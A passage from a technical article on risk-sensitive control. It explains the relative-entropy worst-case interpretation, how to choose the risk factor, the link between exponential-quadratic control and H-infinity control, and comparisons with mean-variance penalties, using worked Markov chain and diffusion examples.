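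This relies on the adversary responding to the action as well as the state. In the game that Biswas and Borkar describe, the adversary's probabilities depend only on the state, so the controller can gain by randomising. Suppose every cost is zero and two actions lead to state B with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9. The risk-sensitive cost is then 0. But if the controller picks each action half the time, no single q is close to both distributions, and at λ = 1 the adversary's best payoff is log 0.6 ≈ −0.51 per period.

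In *A variational formula for risk-sensitive reward*, Anantharam and Borkar (2015) study a decision maker who maximises the growth rate of E[exp(total reward)]. The formula's maximum over models now helps the controller, so the game becomes a team problem in which both players have the same objective. They prove that the best growth rate is the maximum of average reward minus relative entropy per period, taken over policy and model together. In terms of the joint distribution of state, action and next state, this is a concave maximisation over a convex set, so every local optimum is global.

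In a diffusion driven by standard noise, the adversary adds a drift w to the noise and incurs a penalty of |w|²/(2λ) per unit of time. *A variational characterization of the risk-sensitive average reward for controlled diffusions* (2019) identifies the corresponding term in its formula as the rate at which relative entropy accumulates. Anugu and Pang prove that the order in which the controller and the adversary move does not matter here either, and they use the game to show that no history-dependent policy beats the best stationary one.

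### The worst case for the sticky policy

At λ = 0.1 the sticky policy has h_B − h_A = 4.86. The reweighting raises the chance of entering state B from 0.10 to 0.153 and cuts the chance of leaving it from 0.10 to 0.064. The average stay in B lengthens from 10 periods to 15.6, and the system spends 0.153/(0.153 + 0.064) = 70.5% of its time there, so the mean cost is 0.705. The relative entropy is 0.0098 per period, which gives a penalty of 0.0098/λ = 0.098, and 0.705 − 0.098 gives the exact J of 0.607.

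| Risk factor λ | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case chance of entering B | 0.109 | 0.153 | 0.216 | 0.635 |
| Worst-case chance of leaving B | 0.091 | 0.064 | 0.043 | 0.007 |
| Worst-case mean cost | 0.545 | 0.705 | 0.835 | 0.989 |
| Relative entropy per period | 0.0004 | 0.0098 | 0.0286 | 0.0873 |
| Price paid by the adversary | 0.022 | 0.098 | 0.143 | 0.087 |
| J_λ | 0.522 | 0.607 | 0.692 | 0.902 |

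We can use the table to judge a risk factor. Choosing λ = 1 guards against a system that enters the costly state 63% of the time and leaves it once in 142 periods. If nobody who has watched the system would find such a chain plausible, λ = 1 is too cautious.

For the manufacturer's overhaul policy, λ = 0.1 per thousand dollars corresponds to a model in which a slightly worn machine fails in 15.6% of weeks instead of 12.5%, and the average weekly cost is $1,771 instead of $1,667. At λ = 1 per thousand dollars, that machine fails in 49% of weeks, and the average weekly cost is $2,467.

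### Choosing λ from an entropy budget

For small λ, the worst case depends only on the mean μ and the long-run variance σ². The worst-case mean is the average cost when each path is weighted by exp(λ × total cost), which is the derivative of log ρ = λJ_λ. Since λJ_λ ≈ λμ + λ²σ²/2,

worst-case mean ≈ μ + λσ².

The average cost under the adversary's model is about μ + λσ², which exceeds J_λ ≈ μ + λσ²/2 by about λσ²/2. This difference is the penalty on the adversary, and multiplying it by λ gives the relative entropy, about λ²σ²/2 per period. For the sticky policy at λ = 0.1, these formulas give an average cost of 0.725 and a relative entropy of 0.0113, compared with exact values of 0.705 and 0.0098.

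Now suppose that the decision maker is willing to consider any model within relative entropy r per period of the estimated one. The guarantee then bounds the average cost by J_λ + r/λ for every λ, and the best bound comes from minimising over λ. With the approximation for J_λ, the minimum is at

λ = √(2r)/σ, which gives a worst-case mean of about μ + σ√(2r).

This bound is the actual worst case, because the adversary's chain at the best λ uses exactly the budget r and reaches the bound. To choose a policy as well, the decision maker can compute J*_λ for a range of risk factors and pick the one with the lowest J*_λ + r/λ. *Minimax optimal control of stochastic uncertain systems with relative entropy constraints* (Petersen, James and Dupuis, 2000) starts from such a budget, limiting the relative entropy between the assumed and real noise distributions, and studies the worst case.

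The budget r can be set from data. For a chain with two unknown transition probabilities, observed for n periods, the usual 95% confidence region contains roughly the models within relative entropy 3/n of the estimated one, so 300 periods give r = 0.01. For the sticky policy, λ is then about 0.094 and the worst-case mean is about 0.71. The switching policy's worst-case mean is only 0.57, because its σ is a third as large.

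If the sticky policy again earns a rebate of 0.05, the two worst-case means are 0.45 + 1.5√(2r) and 0.5 + 0.5√(2r). They are equal at r = 0.00125, which corresponds to about 2,400 periods of data. A firm with less data than that should give up the rebate even if it doesn't mind fluctuations, because the long-run variance here measures how sensitive the average cost is to errors in the model. With more data, the firm should take the rebate.

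### Errors in a drift

Dupuis, James and Petersen (2000), in *Robust Properties of Risk–Sensitive Control*, applied the guarantee to diffusions. If the real system has an extra drift v, measured in units of the noise, its average cost is at most

J_λ + (1/(2λ)) × average of |v|².

The drift v may be an outside disturbance or an error in the designer's model. When it is a model error, it depends on the state, so a larger state can mean a larger error, which may push the state further away. They show when this feedback stays under control. Suppose that the cost is |X|² and that |v|² ≤ C₁|X|² + C₂. Substituting this into the bound and solving for the average cost gives

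average of |X|² ≤ (J_λ + C₂/(2λ))/(1 − C₁/(2λ)), provided C₁ < 2λ.

For the diffusion dX = −X dt + dW with cost X², the bound is finite for every weakening of the pull toward 0 that leaves the system stable. Suppose the real pull is weaker than assumed, so that dX = −(1 − k)X dt + dW. The error is kX, and C₁ is k². The largest λ with a finite J_λ is 1/2, where J_λ = 1, and the bound is 1/(1 − k²). This is finite for every k below 1, and at k = 1 the real system has no pull left and is no longer stable.

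At k = 0.5, the real average cost is exactly 1. The bound is 1.33 at λ = 0.5, but it equals the real cost at λ = 0.375 because the adversary's worst model at that risk factor is the real system. In general, the worst model weakens the pull from 1 to √(1 − 2λ). The pull vanishes at λ = 1/2, which explains why J_λ breaks down above that threshold.

Dupuis and colleagues also note that the guarantee doesn't cover errors in the strength of a diffusion's noise. An observer can work out this strength exactly from any stretch of the path, however short. Two diffusions with different noise strengths therefore never produce the same path, and their relative entropy is infinite. This matters in practice because noise strength is often hard to estimate from real data. Dupuis and colleagues therefore change the design model so that its noise strength jumps at random between two values, a and A. If the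 design model leaves A at rate η, it stays there for a time T with probability exp(−ηT), so a real system with noise fixed at A has a finite relative entropy of η per unit of time. This change makes the control problem harder.

The same limit applies to Markov chains. No positive λ protects against an error in a probability that the model sets to 0, such as the probability in the manufacturer's model that a new machine is still new a week later. Nor does it protect against an error in the $6,000 cost of a replacement.

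### Systems that affect each other

Selk and Yüksel (2024), in *Robust Decentralized Control of Coupled Systems via Risk Sensitive Control*, apply the guarantee by treating the interaction between systems as the model error. Each of many controllers observes only its own system, although the systems influence one another. Such problems are usually not convex, dynamic programming doesn't apply because no controller has the full state, and the interaction may be hard to model. Selk and Yüksel leave the interaction out of the design model and let each controller solve a separate risk-sensitive problem. They bound the real cost by the risk-sensitive cost of the separate systems plus the relative entropy of the interaction divided by λ. The bound requires λ to be positive, although they introduce it as any real number.

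Two copies of the diffusion above illustrate this. Without interaction, each has an average cost of 0.5, so the total is 1. If each system adds k = 0.5 times its own state to the other's drift, the total cost rises to 1/(1 − k²) = 1.33, while the best bound from the separate systems is 2. The bound is loose because it also covers the case where each system pushes itself away from 0, which raises the cost more than the actual interaction does.

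Selk and Yüksel also show that, for a known amount of model error, the best bound comes from the λ at which the worst-case model is as far from the design model, in relative entropy, as the real system is. As the interaction shrinks to zero, the bound tends to the true cost if λ also shrinks to zero, but more slowly than the square of the interaction's strength. In systems where each member responds to the average of all N members, the relative entropy term is at most a constant divided by λ√N, so controlling each member separately becomes nearly safe when N is large.

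### Are the rival models plausible?

One objection is that the adversary is unrealistic. It knows the policy, targets the states where that policy is most vulnerable, and can change every transition probability that isn't 0 or 1. Real modelling errors aren't chosen to do the most damage. If the decision maker doubts only the sticky policy's chance of leaving B, a relative entropy of 0.0098 allows a worst-case mean of 0.656, but the formula uses 0.705. This extra caution may lead to a worse policy.

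One reply is that nobody has to believe in the worst case, because the guarantee holds for all models within the budget, including the plausible ones. Inspecting the worst-case chain also shows whether λ is too high. The economics paper *Robust estimation and control under commitment* describes the rival models as ones that are hard to distinguish statistically from the decision maker's own. The sticky policy's worst-case chain at λ = 0.1 fits that description. Its total relative entropy over 100 periods is 0.98, so any test that uses 100 periods of data to distinguish it from the original chain has two error probabilities that sum to at least 0.30.

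Another reply is to describe some doubts explicitly. In *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification*, Hansen and Sargent (2022) start from structured models, which a decision maker can write down and justify, and add a concern that each may be misspecified. In the sticky example, the structured models could be chains with different chances of leaving B, and a relative entropy penalty would then only have to cover the remaining misspecification. This answers the objection better than the cloud does, but it requires someone to list the structured models.

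### Is the choice of λ arbitrary?

The mathematics does not determine λ, and different values lead to different policies. Economists who use this approach have tried to tie λ to data. Anderson, Hansen and Sargent, in *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, use statistical detection theory to work out how much misspecification a decision maker should fear, given the historical record. Vladimirov, Petersen and James, in *Risk-sensitive Performance Criteria and Robustness of Quantum Systems*, suggest that describing uncertainty by relative entropy can provide a rational way to choose the risk factor for quantum systems.

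The overhaul policy has four unknown probabilities, and the confidence region for them extends to about 4.7/n. Under the confidence-region rule, a risk factor of 0.1 per thousand dollars then suits a manufacturer with about 900 weeks of records, and 1 per thousand dollars suits one with about three months. The rule still requires an arbitrary choice of confidence level, but most people find "95%" easier to defend than "0.1 per thousand dollars". It also assumes that the system won't change, so a long record doesn't justify a small λ if the machine's supplier may switch to cheaper parts next year.

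Fixing λ also differs from fixing a budget for relative entropy. The slides *Constraint and Multiplier Preferences* (2016) distinguish a decision maker who considers a fixed set of models from one who applies a fixed penalty to relative entropy. With a fixed penalty, the adversary distorts the model more when the policy is more vulnerable. At λ = 0.1, its relative entropy is 0.0098 against the sticky policy and 0.0012 against the switching policy. A fixed budget allows the same relative entropy against both.

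*Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2004) relates several such games to one another and to the max-min theory of Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in which a decision maker judges each option by its worst expected value over a set of models. That theory is based on axioms about choice, so it gives an independent reason to use a fixed set of models. The problem with a fixed penalty is easier to solve because it requires only one multiplicative Bellman equation, whereas a budget requires a search over λ.

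## How does the objective turn into worst-case control?

In a linear system with quadratic costs and Gaussian noise, the adversary's best move is a push proportional to the state. The game between controller and adversary then has an exact solution. The same solution comes from H-infinity control, a design method that protects a system against the worst possible disturbance without using probabilities.

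### The linear system with quadratic cost

Jacobson (1973), in *Optimal stochastic linear systems with exponential performance criteria*, solved the control problem in which the criterion is the expected exponential of a quadratic cost. Peter Whittle developed the theory in the 1980s. The smallest example has one state and one control:

dX = U dt + dW, with cost rate X² + U².

X is the deviation from a target, U is the push that the controller applies, and W is standard noise. For this system the Bellman equation for diffusions reads

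min over u of [uV′ + ½V″ + λ(x² + u²)V] = λJ* V.

1. Try V(x) = exp(λpx²) with an unknown number p > 0. Then V′ = 2λpxV and V″ = (2λp + 4λ²p²x²)V.
2. Insert these and divide by λV. The equation becomes min over u of [p + 2λp²x² + 2pxu + x² + u²] = J*.
3. The bracket is smallest at u = −px, which leaves p + [1 − (1 − 2λ)p²]x² = J*.
4. This must hold for every x, so the factor in front of x² is zero and J* = p.

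The condition in step 4 is a Riccati equation, meaning an equation that is quadratic in the unknown p:

(1 − 2λ)p² = 1.

The best control is therefore U = −pX, and J* = p = 1/√(1 − 2λ).

A risk-neutral controller uses U = −X, so its cost rate is 2X². The formula for the uncontrolled diffusion in the section on breakdown gives J_λ = (1 − √(1 − 4λ))/(2λ).

| Risk factor λ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.49 |
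|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J_λ, best control U = −pX | 1 | 1.118 | 1.291 | 1.414 | 2.236 | 7.071 |
| J_λ, risk-neutral control U = −X | 1 | 1.127 | 1.382 | 2 | infinite | infinite |

The series for the two rows begin 1 + λ + 1.5λ² and 1 + λ + 2λ², so for small λ the rows differ by only about λ²/2. In a model with finitely many actions, a unique risk-neutral optimum stays optimal for small λ. Here the controller can change its push by any amount, and the best gain p changes as soon as λ is nonzero.

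Jacobson pointed out that the best control depends on the strength of the noise. But in the risk-neutral problem, the controller can act as if there were no noise, which control theorists call certainty equivalence. If the noise in the example is s dW, the same steps give (1 − 2λs²)p² = 1 and J* = s²p, so a noisier system needs stronger control.

### Why no controller works beyond λ = 1/2

For a general gain k, the control U = −kX has

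J_λ = [k − √(k² − 2λ(1 + k²))]/(2λ)

as long as the expression under the root isn't negative. Beyond that point J_λ is infinite, so gain k works up to λ = k²/(2(1 + k²)). This threshold is 1/4 for k = 1 and 0.45 for k = 3. It approaches 1/2 as k grows but never reaches it.

Under gain k, an excursion to a high level x that lasts for a time t has probability about exp(−k²x²t/2). A larger k makes such excursions rarer but raises the control cost during them, which is k²x² per unit of time. At λ = 1/2, the weight from this control cost alone, exp(k²x²t/2), offsets the small probability.

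When λ > 1/2, the expected exponential of the cost becomes infinite under every control after a finite time, π/(2√(2λ − 1)). That is 1.57 time units at λ = 1 and 11.1 at λ = 0.51. With noise of strength s, the condition becomes λs² > 1/2. *Risk-Sensitive Model Predictive Control* (2021) uses "neurotic breakdown" for a problem that has no solution because the decision maker is too risk-averse. *On the Convergence of the Iterative Linear Exponential Quadratic Gaussian Algorithm* (2019) gives the finite-horizon version for any linear system, where again only the product of the risk factor and the noise variance determines whether the objective is defined.

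The quadratic equation behind the formula for J_λ also has a larger root, with a plus sign before the square root. Bellman equations of this type can have many solutions, and *On the structure of solutions of ergodic type Bellman equation* (2006) shows that the one tied to a diffusion that keeps returning has a special role. In the example, this is the smaller root, under which the adversary's worst-case system is still stable, whereas under the larger root that system would run away from 0.

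### The same Riccati equation from a game

Now remove the noise and let an opponent choose a disturbance d, so that dX/dt = U + d. The controller wants to keep the total of X² + U² low, and the opponent wants it high but pays γ²d² for its own effort. If the value of the game from state x is px², then

min over u, max over d, of [2px(u + d) + x² + u² − γ²d²] = 0.

The best choices are u = −px and d = px/γ², and substituting them gives (1 − 1/γ²)p² = 1. With 1/γ² = 2λ, this is the Riccati equation of the risk-sensitive problem, so the two problems have the same optimal control.

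The coefficient γ² = 1/(2λ) matches the relative-entropy penalty of d²/(2λ) for adding a drift d to a diffusion. At λ = 0.2, the adversary's best disturbance is d = 0.516X, which reduces the net pull toward 0 from 1.291 to 0.775. At the threshold, the net pull vanishes.

Jacobson found this equivalence in 1973, along with a cooperative game that corresponds to the risk-seeking case. Cui, Başar and Jiang (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, give the version for discrete time and many dimensions, where p is a matrix. Each step of the Riccati equation first inflates the future cost matrix to allow for the worst disturbance, then solves an ordinary quadratic problem with the inflated matrix. The game and the risk-sensitive problem have the same matrix p and the same optimal controller, but their objective values differ.

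### H-infinity control

H-infinity control bounds the worst-case ratio of output energy to disturbance energy. In the example, a controller achieves the level γ if, starting from X = 0,

∫(X² + U²) dt ≤ γ² ∫d² dt

for every disturbance d and every horizon. The smallest such γ is the H-infinity norm of the controlled system. As *Regret Bounds for Episodic Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2024) notes, the disturbance here is deterministic and unknown, whereas the exponential criterion takes an expectation over random noise.

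Under U = −kX, the worst disturbance is a constant push, because fast oscillations largely cancel before they move the state. A constant d drives X to d/k, where the cost rate is (1 + k²)d²/k², so the norm is √(1 + k²)/k. The risk-neutral gain k = 1 has norm √2 ≈ 1.414. Higher gains bring the norm closer to 1, the lowest value any controller can approach.

These levels correspond to thresholds of the exponential objective through λ = 1/(2γ²). A norm of √2 gives λ = 1/4, where J_λ becomes infinite for the risk-neutral control, and the level 1 gives λ = 1/2. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2019), in *Policy Optimization for H2 Linear Control with H∞ Robustness Guarantee*, state the general result, which they credit to Glover and Doyle, that the usable gains are those that stabilise the system and keep its H-infinity norm below 1/√(2λ). A control that minimises J_λ in a linear-quadratic problem therefore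 satisfies an H-infinity bound, even if the bound is not imposed as a constraint.

The bound also covers errors in the model. If the norm is below γ, the small-gain theorem guarantees that the system stays stable when an unmodelled stable component that amplifies signals by less than 1/γ feeds the output back in as a disturbance. At λ = 0.2, this guaranteed margin of 1/γ is 0.63. The optimal gain has a norm of 1.265, so its actual margin is 0.79, compared with 0.71 for the risk-neutral gain.

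For most systems, no formula is known for the best achievable level γ. *Competitive Control* (2021) describes the usual procedure, which is to fix γ, check whether a controller achieves it, and narrow in on the smallest achievable γ by bisection. For the exponential objective, this means searching for the largest λ at which some controller has a finite cost.

The threshold drops if the controller has only noisy measurements of the state. *State-space solutions to standard H2 and H∞ control problems* shows that a controller can then achieve the level γ only if two Riccati equations, one for control and one for estimation, have suitable solutions and the largest eigenvalue of their product is below γ². If the controller in the example observes X plus independent noise of unit strength, both equations have the solution 1/√(1 − 1/γ²), and the product condition requires γ² > 2. The measurement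 noise therefore raises the best level from 1 to √2 and halves the largest usable λ from 1/2 to 1/4.

### Which of the robust controllers?

Many controllers satisfy an H-infinity bound. In the example with γ² = 2.5 (λ = 0.2), every gain above 0.816 does. Glover and Doyle (1988), in *Relations between H∞ and risk sensitive controllers*, proved that the risk-sensitive optimal controller is the one that maximises an entropy integral among all controllers meeting the bound. *State-space formulae for all stabilizing controllers that satisfy an H∞-norm bound* (1988) describes all of these controllers explicitly. That paper's risk parameter θ equals −2λ, so θ is negative in the risk-averse case.

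For the example, the integral can be written out. Let A(ω) = (1 + k²)/(ω² + k²) be the factor by which the controlled system turns disturbance energy at frequency ω into cost. Then

J_λ = −(1/(2λ)) × (1/2π) ∫ log(1 − 2λA(ω)) dω,

and the entropy is this integral with the opposite sign. As λ goes to 0, the right side becomes the plain integral of A(ω)/2π, which is the average cost. The average cost thus counts all frequencies equally, and the H-infinity norm depends only on the highest value of A(ω). J_λ lies in between, since the logarithm penalises high values of A(ω) more than proportionally. When the highest value reaches 1/(2λ), the logarithm becomes infinite there, and any further increase makes J_λ infinite.

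The integral is still finite at that point, so a falling cost doesn't guarantee that a learning algorithm stays among the usable controllers, as Zhang and colleagues show. In the risk-neutral problem, the average cost (1 + k²)/(2k) goes to infinity as the gain k approaches 0, where the system becomes unstable, so an algorithm that keeps lowering the cost stays away from that edge. At λ = 0.2, however, J_λ is only 2.04 at k = 0.816, the edge of the usable gains. Zhang and colleagues also prove that two standard gradient methods, natural policy gradient and Gauss-Newton, never leave the usable set and converge to the best controller.

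Cui and colleagues use two nested loops. The inner loop finds the worst disturbance for the current controller, and the outer loop improves the controller. They prove that the number of inner steps needed doesn't grow as the outer loop proceeds, and that small errors in each step leave the result close to the optimum. A version of the algorithm learns from data without a model.

### High gains near the threshold

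A designer who wants the most robust controller might choose λ just below 1/2. The table shows what this does in the example.

| Risk factor λ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best gain p | 1 | 1.12 | 1.29 | 1.58 | 2.24 | 7.07 |
| H-infinity norm | 1.414 | 1.342 | 1.265 | 1.183 | 1.095 | 1.010 |
| Average cost | 1 | 1.006 | 1.033 | 1.107 | 1.342 | 3.606 |
| Long-run variance σ² | 2 | 1.81 | 1.65 | 1.55 | 1.61 | 3.68 |

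Raising λ from 0 to 0.2 achieves about a third of the possible improvement in the norm and increases the average cost by 3%. Raising it from 0.4 to 0.49 achieves another fifth but nearly triples the average cost. Beyond λ = 1/3, raising λ increases the long-run variance as well as the average cost, while making extreme excursions rarer still.

The gain grows without limit. A real motor can't deliver an arbitrarily strong push, and a high gain magnifies measurement errors and can excite vibrations that the model leaves out. *Benign Nonconvex Landscapes in Optimal and Robust Control, Part II* (2024) has a similar example with an unstable system, in which the controller reaches the best H-infinity level, 1, only as its gain goes to infinity.

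Whether the exponential objective leads to high gains depends on the model, though. Take the discrete-time version x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t + w_t, with standard normal noise and cost x² + u². As λ rises from 0 to its threshold of 1/4, the best gain rises only from 0.62 to 1, and the average cost rises from 1.62 to 2. A gain of 1 cancels the whole deviation in one step, and a higher gain would overshoot. High gains arise in the continuous-time model because nothing in it limits how fast the controller can react. A designer can add the delay or the limit on the push to the model, or keep λ well below the threshold.

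Wang and Chapman (2021), in *Risk-averse autonomous systems*, raise a similar concern about worst-case design in general. They consider it suitable when engineers know the bounds on the disturbances, those bounds don't change unexpectedly, and the resulting policy isn't too cautious to use. They note that it has been very successful in aerospace. An H-infinity bound doesn't need a limit on the size of the disturbance, because it penalizes the disturbance's energy instead, but the resulting policy may still be too cautious.

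### Raising λ with the noise fixed

In the linear system, a finite λ already reaches the limits of worst-case control. If costs are bounded, J_λ is finite for every λ, so we can let λ go to infinity. The adversary's penalty r(Q)/λ for changing the model then goes to zero, and the adversary can pick any chain whose transitions the original model allows, however unlikely they are.

For a finite chain under a fixed policy, J_λ therefore rises, as λ grows, to the highest average cost around any cycle of possible transitions. If every possible transition has probability at least q, the adversary can keep the chain on that cycle with a relative entropy of at most log(1/q) per period, so J_λ is within log(1/q)/λ of this limit.

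In the worst loop for the manufacturer's machine, every new machine fails within a week, so the limit is $3,000 a week under all four policies in the first section's table. The limit alone gives a planner no reason to prefer the overhaul policy to replacing every worn machine. At λ = 10 per thousand dollars, J_λ is close to the limit but still differs between the policies. It is $2,861 for the overhaul policy, $2,896 for replacing in conditions 2 and 3, $2,950 for replacing only in condition 3, and $3,000 for replacing every worn machine.

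### Shrinking the noise while λ grows

Another route to worst-case control takes into account how unlikely events are. Suppose that each period independently costs 1 with probability exp(−b/ε) and 0 otherwise, where b > 0 is fixed and ε is small. If ε stays fixed and λ goes to infinity, J_λ goes to 1 for every b. If instead λ = 1/ε and ε goes to 0, the costly outcome contributes exp((1 − b)/ε) to each period's expected exponential cost, and J_λ goes to 1 − b when b is below 1 and to 0 otherwise. This second limit is the value of a deterministic game in which an adversary can cause a cost of 1 by accepting a penalty of b.

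For diffusions, Biswas and Borkar set the noise variance to ε/(2γ²) and the risk factor to 1/ε, so their product is always 1/(2γ²). In the linear example, the optimal gain is therefore the same for every ε, and J* shrinks to 0 in proportion to ε if γ > 1. In general, as ε goes to 0, the Bellman equation becomes the equation of a noise-free game with a penalty of γ²|v|² on the disturbance v.

Biswas and Borkar report a theorem that makes the link to the H-infinity norm exact for a nonlinear system without control. It has the following conditions:

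- The drift b(x) has bounded derivatives, vanishes at 0, and draws any two paths together at a rate of at least some κ > 0.
- The noise strength is constant.
- The cost is |h(x)|², where h vanishes at 0 and both h and its derivatives are bounded.

Under these conditions, a system starting at 0 satisfies the H-infinity bound at level γ if and only if the risk-sensitive cost goes to 0 as ε does. The limit of the risk-sensitive cost is the largest long-run average of cost minus γ²|v|² that a disturbance can produce. If a disturbance could make the total of cost minus γ²|v|² positive once, then letting the system return to near 0 and repeating the disturbance would make the long-run average positive.

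The system dX = −X dt + noise with cost X²/(1 + X²) meets the conditions. Holding X at x requires a disturbance v = x, which gains x²/(1 + x²) − γ²x² per unit of time. The maximum gain is (1 − γ)² for γ < 1 and 0 for γ ≥ 1, so the H-infinity norm is 1. At γ = 0.5, the risk-sensitive cost tends to 0.25 as the noise disappears, although the noise-free system would stay at 0 with zero cost.

The theorem excludes the linear-quadratic example because that example has unbounded cost. Fleming and McEneaney treated systems with a controller and a fixed risk factor. They assumed a bounded cost with a bounded gradient, constant noise strength, and a drift that has bounded derivatives and draws paths together under every action. They took logarithms in the Bellman equation to turn it into the equation of a game, and proved that the resulting equation has a solution and that the minimising actions give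 an optimal stationary policy.

Other work extends the small-noise limit beyond diffusions. Baras and James (1997), in *Robust and Risk-Sensitive Output Feedback Control for Finite State Machines*, use it to relate a deterministic robust problem to a risk-sensitive one for finite-state systems whose state the controller observes only indirectly. *A Small-Noise Analysis of Controlled Functional Differential Equations with Gaussian Noise* (2026) covers systems whose behaviour depends on their past and whose noise may have a long memory. The limit is again the value of a deterministic game, and the noise covariance determines which disturbances the adversary can use.

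### Noise with heavy tails

The link between J_λ and H-infinity control depends on Gaussian noise. If the noise in a linear system has heavier tails, the exponential of a quadratic cost can have an infinite expectation at every positive λ. *Ergodic-Risk Constrained Policy Optimization* (Talebi and Li, 2025) proposes a criterion for linear systems that only needs the noise to have a finite fourth moment.

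One approach is to choose a quadratic function g of state and control, and define the surprise in each period as the difference between g's value and the value expected one period earlier. The sum of these surprises over t periods, divided by √t, provably approaches a normal distribution. The average cost is then minimised subject to a cap on the long-run average of the squared surprises. If g depends only on the state, this amounts to an ordinary risk-neutral problem with a heavier penalty on deviations of the state, so the best controller is still linear. The algorithm alternates between solving that problem and adjusting the extra penalty until the cap holds.

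The method was tested on a model of the X-29, an experimental aircraft, with heavy-tailed noise and a strong simulated gust every 500 steps. With the squared surprises capped at 80% of the standard controller's level, the average cost rose by only about a quarter of a percent, and the aircraft withstood the gusts better than under the standard controller.

However, the criterion cannot replace the long-run variance σ², because it measures how hard each period's g is to predict one step ahead and ignores how long a bad spell lasts. With the period's cost as g, the average squared surprise in the two-state example is 0.09 for the sticky policy and 0.25 for the switching policy. The long-run variances are 2.25 and 0.25, so the two measures rank the policies in opposite order. Using the relative value function h as g would give σ² exactly. In a linear system with quadratic cost, h is quadratic,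 as their theorem requires, but it changes with the controller, which makes the constrained problem harder.

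## How does it compare with penalising variance directly?

A decision maker who dislikes fluctuations could skip the exponential and minimise the mean cost plus w times its variance, for some weight w. Harry Markowitz proposed this trade-off for investment portfolios in 1952, in a single-period model. For a system that runs for many periods, the penalty could use either the one-period variance or the long-run variance σ².

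### Penalising the one-period variance

Filar, Kallenberg and Lee (1989), in *Variance-Penalized Markov Decision Processes*, penalise variation in the stream of rewards. They work with state-action frequencies x(i,a), the long-run share of periods in which the system is in state i and the decision maker takes action a. For costs, the mean is μ = Σ x(i,a)c(i,a), and the one-period variance is Σ x(i,a)c(i,a)² − μ². Both sums are linear in x, but the −μ² term makes the objective concave, so it can have several local minima.

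Suppose a firm can pay either 0 or 1 in each period, and w = 2. If it always pays 1, the mean is 1, the variance is 0 and the score is 1. If it pays 0 in a share q of the periods, the score is 1 + q − 2q², which is above 1 for q between 0 and one half. A search that changes the policy a little at a time therefore never moves away from always paying 1, although always paying 0 has a lower score of 0.

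The method in *Mean-Variance Policy Iteration for Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) has the same weakness. It uses the fact that the variance is the smallest average of (c − y)² over all numbers y. It fixes y at the current mean, solves an ordinary average-cost problem with cost c + w(c − y)², updates y and repeats. If the firm starts by paying 1, then y = 1, so paying scores 1 and the free option scores 2, and the method stops with the firm still paying.

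Fixing the mean at a chosen level removes the difficulty, because μ² is then a constant. *Mean-variance tradeoffs in an undiscounted MDP* (Sobel, 1994) uses this to find the best combinations of mean and variance with a linear program that has only one more constraint than the one for the ordinary average-cost problem.

One-period variance is the right measure when the harm comes from each period's deviation from the average cost. *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes with Combined Metrics of Mean and Variance* (2020) gives the example of a power grid, where variance measures how stable the output is. But one-period variance ignores the order of the costs, so it can't distinguish the switching policy from the sticky one.

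A variance penalty also needs a reference point. *Variability Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* distinguishes two definitions of variance that generally differ. If a coin flip in the first period puts a system permanently in a state that costs 0 or one that costs 1, the variance around the average the system settles at is 0, while the variance around the expected average is 0.25.

### Penalising the variance of the total

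The variance of the total cost accounts for long spells, but it is much harder to minimise. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, prove that finding the policy with the highest mean total reward over a finite horizon, under a limit on the variance, is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. They also show that a policy can do better by randomising or by using the history as well as the current state. *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) still calls mean-variance optimisation of dynamic systems a long-standing open problem.

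The exponential objective avoids this because of a short identity. Write ρ(Z) for the entropic risk measure (1/λ) log E[exp(λZ)]. Let X be the cost of the first period, Y the cost of all later periods, and ρ(Y | first period) the entropic risk of Y given everything observed in the first period. Then

ρ(X + Y) = (1/λ) log E[exp(λX) × E[exp(λY) | first period]]

= (1/λ) log E[exp(λ(X + ρ(Y | first period)))] = ρ(X + ρ(Y | first period)).

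The risk of the total cost is therefore a one-period risk in which a certainty equivalent replaces the uncertain future cost. Repeating this step splits the horizon into single periods, which is why a Bellman equation exists. Among measures that depend only on the distribution of the cost, the mean and the maximum also have this property, and under mild conditions no others do.

The corresponding formula for variance has two separate parts:

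Var(X + Y) = E[Var(Y | first period)] + Var(X + E[Y | first period]).

The second part depends on how the expected future cost differs between the possible outcomes of the first period. Someone who has seen that outcome no longer has a reason to care about this part.

For example, suppose a decision maker tosses a fair coin and pays 4 on heads and nothing on tails. After tails, they may choose to throw away 1. The scores below use w = 1/2, the weight that corresponds to λ = 1.

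| Plan | Mean | Variance | Mean plus half the variance | Entropic risk at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the money | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3.33 |
| Throw away 1 after tails | 2.5 | 2.25 | 3.63 | 3.36 |

Before the flip, throwing money away is better under the variance formula because it brings the two outcomes closer together. After tails, keeping the money is better under the same formula because it has a certain cost of 0 rather than 1. The plan is time-inconsistent, meaning the decision maker will want to abandon it later even though nothing unexpected has happened. Biswas and Borkar give this inconsistency as one reason researchers turned from mean plus variance to the exponential.

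### Dominated costs

Another defect of the plan to throw money away is that it never costs less than the alternative and sometimes costs more. Entropic risk can't favour such a plan. If the alternative's cost Z is never above the plan's cost W, then exp(λZ) is never above exp(λW) for λ > 0, and taking expectations and logarithms preserves the order.

In the long run, the variance formula can prefer a policy whose cost is never lower and sometimes higher. At λ = 1 it gives the sticky policy a value of 1.625, so it ranks a certain cost of 1 in every period as better, although the sticky policy never costs more than 1. Using the one-period variance leads to the same mistake at larger weights, because the score under either policy is 0.5 + 0.25w, which is above 1 once w exceeds 2.

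Converted to costs, a result of Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz implies that the mean plus λ/2 times the variance never ranks a dominated cost first, as long as no cost being compared can fall more than 1/λ below its mean. The coin example breaks this condition, because 1/λ is 1 and the cost can be 2 below its mean. Over a long horizon, the total cost of almost any random system breaks it too.

### What the exponential gives up

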